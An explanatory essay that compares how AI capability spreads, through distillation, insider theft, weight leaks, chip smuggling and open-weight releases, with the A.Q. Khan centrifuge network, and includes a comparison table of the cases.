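Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is often legitimate, and developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models and recently tightened their terms, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026).

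OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. That month Anthropic published the most detailed allegations so far. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek.

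DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the model underneath R1 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. That text plausibly explains some similarities between the models, but DeepSeek's answer does not address Anthropic's later allegation about fraudulent accounts.

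Outsiders cannot easily check either account, because the American companies hold the traffic records and the developers they accuse hold the training data. The companies also compete with those developers. Many critics considered the complaint hypocritical, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on other people's writing without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

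Even if Anthropic's figures are correct, distillation replaced only a small part of the training. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 16 million of them would total 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 450 times as many. Good answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, especially for teaching a model to reason or write software. But a company can learn from them efficiently only if it already has a capable model and the chips to train it. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation contributes compared with published research and their own ideas.

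### Insider theft and the question of stolen weights

In the clearest court case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

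The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They would have been useful to somebody building a large data centre, but they did not contain a finished model. Ding's company would still have needed the hardware and experienced engineers, and there is no public sign that the company built anything comparable to Google's systems.

Like Khan, Ding had legitimate access to secrets and took them to build something in his home country. Google was slow to notice the copying, but it acted faster than the Dutch authorities had with Khan, who worked in the Netherlands for more than three years and left freely. In late 2023 Google discovered that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and it then searched his past activity. US authorities arrested him in March 2024, less than a year after the main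 copying ended.

There is no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's secret weights, but there have been less serious breaches and leaks. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. That March somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked the weights of an older Mistral model.

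The absence of a confirmed theft is only moderate evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet. But thieves have limited gains to make, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Somebody who can wait that long gets a similar model for free without risking prison.

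### Chip-making know-how

Unlike model weights, the skill of making advanced chips is hard to copy. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names chip manufacturing as China's first bottleneck and software as the second. Software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation than Nvidia's, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

Much of the skill moves with employees. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, hired Liang Mong-song, a former research director at Taiwan's TSMC, in 2017 and later produced much more advanced chips. Hiring an experienced engineer is usually legal, but in other cases employees took documents. In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese company. Memory is one of the limits on Huawei's output of AI chips.

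The most ambitious attempt is to copy ASML's machines for printing circuits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It produced the necessary light but had not made working chips. The government's target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Copying chipmaking machines is the part of AI's spread that most resembles the spread of the centrifuge. Khan's South African workshop had drawings and machine tools but could not make a rotor. The Shenzhen team has a great deal of money and experienced engineers who know how ASML's machines work, but it still has difficulty finding suppliers that can make extremely precise optics.

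In the 1970s, Dutch officials had little power to stop engineers from advising foreign enrichment plants. The American rules of October 2022, perhaps influenced by the Khan affair, restrict what Americans may do to support advanced chip manufacturing in China, even when they send no equipment. The rules cannot stop engineers of other nationalities from going to work there.

### The free release of weights

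AI models spread mostly by legal means. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other developers have published the weights of capable models for anyone to download. Meta counted a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025. Many of these were repeat downloads, so the number of users was much smaller, but no smuggling network has a comparable reach. By contrast, Urenco never gave away its centrifuges, and Khan charged for all the technology he supplied.

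Illicit channels matter little to a small country, company or criminal group that wants to use a capable model, because it can download one. They matter more to a developer trying to match the American leaders, for whom downloading is not enough. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, so illicit transfer has contributed substantially to what Chinese companies can train. Legal purchases and domestic production still supplied most of the chips, and Epoch AI's total excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

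The legal and illicit channels also overlap. If a Chinese developer trains a model on smuggled chips or on answers from Claude and publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them benefits from the violation without breaking any rules themselves. Khan's network, by contrast, had to find a buyer, make the parts and ship them separately for each country.

### AI beside the Khan network

| Case | Who had access | What they took | Skill still needed | Time until it worked | How others found out |
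|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Pakistan | metallurgist at a Urenco contractor | centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers | building and running a plant | 28 months to first enriched uranium, about 10 years to enough for a bomb | a colleague's warnings, then purchases abroad |
| Khan's network and Libya | Khan and his suppliers | parts, drawings and manuals | assembling, connecting and running centrifuges | never | intelligence on the network, a diverted ship, Libya's own disclosure |
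| Smuggled chips | traders, server company staff and cloud companies | finished chips | building a data centre and training models | probably months | missing stock, trade records and journalists |
| Distillation | any customer | a model's answers | training a capable model to learn from them | probably weeks or months | unusual traffic |
| Google's files | software engineer | designs for chips and data centre software | nearly everything else | no known result | an investor event, then the company's records |
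| Stolen frontier weights (no confirmed case) | trusted staff or hackers | the finished model | running it on suitable chips | hours or days | perhaps never |

Smuggled chips are a better purchase than Libya's centrifuge parts because they arrive finished, so the buyer does not have to make a rotor or balance a machine. But a company without capable engineers would waste most of the chips' capacity. DeepSeek's strength predates the export controls. Its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its engineers had also spent years making computers respond as fast as possible for financial trading. Libya had no comparable organisation to use what Khan supplied.

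Stolen weights would remove most of this need for skill, since a buyer with suitable chips and a few competent engineers could run a copied model almost at once. Governments had 16 years to notice and break up Khan's sales network because each customer needed a long series of deliveries. They would not have years to interrupt the theft of a model.

But a stolen model goes out of date much faster than a stolen centrifuge design. Khan brought a centrifuge design home to Pakistan in 1975, and Iran was still using a version of it when it began enriching steadily more than 30 years later. A thief who wanted to keep up with the leading AI developers would have to steal again every few months, and each attempt would give the victim another chance to notice.
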